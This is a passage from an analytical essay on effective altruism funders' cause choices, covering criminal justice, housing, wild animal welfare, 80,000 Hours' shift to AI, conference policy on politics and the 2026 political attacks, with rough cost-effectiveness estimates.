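Sempere also made his own estimate for a hypothetical national campaign costing $2 billion to $20 billion, with a 1 to 10 per cent chance of cutting the prison population by between a quarter and three-quarters. He put its cost at about $8,160 per healthy year of life, against $245 for the Against Malaria Foundation. The $245 figure is higher than the roughly $70 implied by GiveWell's Nigerian figures, partly because Sempere assumes that the lives saved are shorter and less healthy. His estimate for a campaign to close Rikers Island, a New York jail, was much lower, at $837. That is about 3.4 times his figure for the Against Malaria Foundation, which is close to the funder's own ratio.

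His inputs are guesses. He assumed that a year in prison is as bad for the prisoner as losing anything from a fifth of a healthy year to six healthy years, and he left out the money taxpayers would save and any crimes by people released early. The ratio of 3 or 4 for the best projects seems more believable than the ratio of 33 for the national campaign, because two separate estimates roughly agree on the lower ratio.

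#### Whether politics drove the choice

Sempere doubted that a utilitarian would start with American prisons. He was unsure why the funders had, but considered several explanations, including the value of learning about a new area, a wish to look less strange to outsiders, and the funders' progressive views. He also found that large criminal justice grants rose in the months after mid-2019, when the organisation announced that GiveWell's charities were becoming harder to outperform.

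The slow exit could reflect political attachment, but promises to staff and grantees would have slowed it too. The timing is better evidence of whether the funder was following political salience. The murder of George Floyd in May 2020 put American policing and prisons at the centre of national politics, and the funder left the following year. A foundation that followed salience would have stayed and probably expanded its work.

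The political damage continued after the programme ended. In the discussion under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Moskovitz wrote that many people in San Francisco reviled him and Tuna for supporting Chesa Boudin, the district attorney whom voters recalled in 2022. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and the only link was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported him. The issue had looked bipartisan in 2014 but had become a liability, and the funder couldn't control what people associated with its grants.

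### Housing

Zoning reform had almost no organised supporters in 2014. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, made small early grants to groups that wanted cities to allow more homes, which made Coefficient the biggest funder of the new "Yes in My Backyard" movement. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits its grantees with leading campaigns for major laws in New York and California. New York expects its package to produce 80,000 new homes over 15 years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*.

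Housing reform, like criminal justice reform, mainly helps people in a rich country, and criminal justice was dropped for that reason. Housing reform can still be justified on cause-neutral grounds if advocacy costs little enough. Suppose each of the 80,000 homes is worth $75,000 more to its residents than it cost to build, for a total of $6 billion. A dollar does roughly a hundredth as much good for someone with 100 times the income of a GiveDirectly recipient, so the $6 billion does as much good as $60 million in cash for poor households. About $10 million in grants at GiveWell's current bar would do the same amount of good.

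Spending $1 million on advocacy would then do more good than those grants if it raised the chance of reform by more than 10 percentage points. The first funder might achieve that where hardly anyone else is organising. It becomes harder as other donors arrive, and the early successes are a reason to expect that they will.

### Leaving wild animals and invertebrates

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving. Its statement didn't list them, but a commenter on Berger's post named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and research into whether AI systems could have morally important experiences (known as digital minds).

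Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It said it was "very likely" passing up significant opportunities for impact. Open Philanthropy's staff did not make the decision.

Moskovitz gave further reasons in the comments. He wrote that he had thought about insect welfare for a long time and was not yet convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. Every new area also took up his energy and political influence, which were scarcer than money. He objected when readers reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity. But he also wrote that he would rather give up the potential value of funding the online rationalist community than go on feeling responsible for it.

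Some of these reasons are compatible with cause neutrality. An impartial donor who gives insects a very low welfare range will rank them low. A cause-neutral funder can also consider harm to its other work. Suppose a $3 million programme does five times as much good per dollar as the rest of a $1 billion portfolio. Moving the money to the rest of the portfolio would lose as much good as $12 million of spending there achieves. But if the programme made the rest of the portfolio 1.2 per cent less effective, by using up leaders' time or driving away allies, dropping it would do about as much good as keeping it.

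However, nobody published such an estimate, and the statement reads as though conviction and attention led the funders to their decision despite the expected impact. The funders were more open about this than most foundations are.

The withdrawal saved little money but had a large effect on the field. Meyer Shorb, the director of Wild Animal Initiative, wrote in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024) that Open Philanthropy had been providing about half of the organisation's budget, or $2 million a year. That is less than 0.2 per cent of what Coefficient directed in 2025. The Navigation Fund, a new foundation, offered about $1 million to cover the second half of 2026. Wild Animal Initiative still expected to cut its spending, perhaps by 40 per cent, mostly by reducing grants to academic researchers. Meyer Shorb knew of no other funder with both the money and the interest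 to replace Open Philanthropy.

The withdrawal was partly temporary. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again, though the announcement didn't mention wild animals or invertebrates. EA Funds, another of the movement's funders, has continued in the field, and its *July to December 2025* lists a grant for someone to lead work on shrimp, other invertebrates and wild animals. In the interview that Smith published in September 2026, Berger said that being weird is a drawback, but that philanthropy is well suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument and that most people wouldn't necessarily vote for. Work on wild animals fits that description.

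### Donors who arrive with a cause

Coefficient now works with many donors besides Good Ventures. These other donors supplied about 15 per cent of the money it raised or directed in 2024, and more than $200 million of the $1 billion or more it directed in 2025. Open Philanthropy said that nearly all of them come with fairly well-defined interests, and warned that its spread of grants no longer reflected what its leaders would recommend if they had no constraints.

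An adviser can therefore be neutral between causes even when the money it directs is not allocated neutrally. Coefficient tries to equalise the good done by the next dollar within each area, but only "sometimes" across areas. It also divides its resources among different moral outlooks before comparing grants. A small donor who copies Coefficient's split, believing it shows which causes are best, also copies other donors' preferences.

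### 80,000 Hours and AI

80,000 Hours first put risks from AI at the top of its list of problems in 2016. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of very capable AI go well. It kept its older material on pandemics, factory farming and other problems but planned to do much less new work on them.

By Hutchinson's test, this can be the result of cause-neutral reasoning. The ranking came nine years before the change of focus, when few people outside the field took the subject seriously, so news coverage can't explain the ranking. Coefficient has moved the same way, raising its spending on technical AI safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger initially doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, but changed his mind as AI kept improving.

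An organisation that stops studying other causes can no longer discover that it chose the wrong one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some other problem is twice as good to work on, and that research costing 5 per cent of the budget would reveal whether it is. An organisation that pays for the research does 4.5 per cent more good in expectation than one that doesn't (0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045). 80,000 Hours can rely on other researchers for this work, but only if it still acts on what they find.

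Careers also differ from donations. Someone who is good at running clinics gets little from a site that mostly discusses AI, even if its ranking of problems is right. The change therefore disadvantages some readers in a way that the ranking doesn't reflect.

### Keeping politics out of the conference

Commenters on the EA Forum said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, allowed no sessions on democracy at its San Francisco conference in early 2026 and cited the rules for tax-exempt charities. American law forbids such charities to campaign for or against candidates but lets them discuss policy, so these rules alone would not require such a ban. Some commenters suspected that the Centre feared the administration. Another had heard from an employee that the policy was more improvised than planned.

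A few participants organised their own democracy event alongside the conference and said it was well attended. A conference host can have good reasons for caution, since losing its tax status would harm all its work. But a movement that compares causes needs somewhere to do so, and a subject that people can discuss only at unofficial events is less likely to be considered carefully. The trade-off would be easier to judge if the Centre explained what it forbids and why.

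Coefficient discusses the subject openly and funds some of it. When Smith suggested to Berger that American democracy might be falling apart, Berger answered that Coefficient doesn't spend more on it partly because "it's not as neglected". In 2014, Karnofsky mainly doubted whether the proposed reforms would do much good even if they passed, because past attempts to reform the political system had not clearly done more good than harm. He also thought the Hewlett Foundation might bring in other funders. A neutral funder can cite either crowding or doubts about effectiveness, but the two reasons lead to different decisions. If crowding is the only problem, a funder should look for neglected parts of the field, such as poll monitoring in contested districts, but if nobody knows what works, it should pay for research first.

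### The attacks of 2026

AI safety was hardly a political issue when Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding it in 2015. Open Philanthropy reported that by 2024 a well-organised lobby had formed against regulating AI for safety. The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in September 2026 therefore grew out of a cause that the movement's funders had chosen when hardly anyone was paying attention to it.

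This will tend to happen when a neutral funder draws attention to a neglected problem and solving it would take money or power away from somebody. Rules that slow AI development threaten companies that sell AI and officials who want the United States to build it fastest, while bed nets don't threaten anyone in the same way.

The movement's opponents can also point to its funding. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of executives at Anthropic, the AI company, whose planned stock market listing should create many new donors. Coefficient could then seem to be promoting one company's interests. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

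Critics on the left use the same facts to make a different complaint. Crary objects to unexamined fortunes and Lechterman to private donors deciding public questions, and both objections become stronger as the sums grow. Smith quotes an estimate that the new philanthropic assets from Anthropic and OpenAI total $370 billion. If the owners gave away a tenth each year, they would give roughly ten times what governments and donors together spent on malaria in 2025, but still less than a tenth of all American giving.

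There is little sign that avoiding partisan causes protected the movement, and the avoidance was never complete. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he felt anxious about retribution for the national political work he and Tuna were doing that year, which he called "arguably not even EA". Opponents have little reason to distinguish a foundation's grants from its founders' politics. The administration's proposed cuts also included malaria programmes, despite their distance from party conflict.

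Caution may still have helped in ways that are hard to see. A movement openly allied with the Democrats would have given the administration an easier target, and might have lost the support of the Republican legislators who helped keep malaria funding level. No similar movement took the opposite course, so there is nothing to compare effective altruism with.

Coefficient has responded by engaging with more of the political spectrum. Good Ventures also announced in October 2025 that it would consider a wider range of AI policy work from the right of centre. The earlier limit seems hard to defend on neutral grounds, because a cause that depends on legislators from both parties needs advocates both will listen to. In July 2026 Coefficient hired its first managing director of public policy, Caleb Watney, from a nonpartisan think tank. He oversees its work on American AI policy, its fund for housing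 and economic growth, and its relations with government, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).
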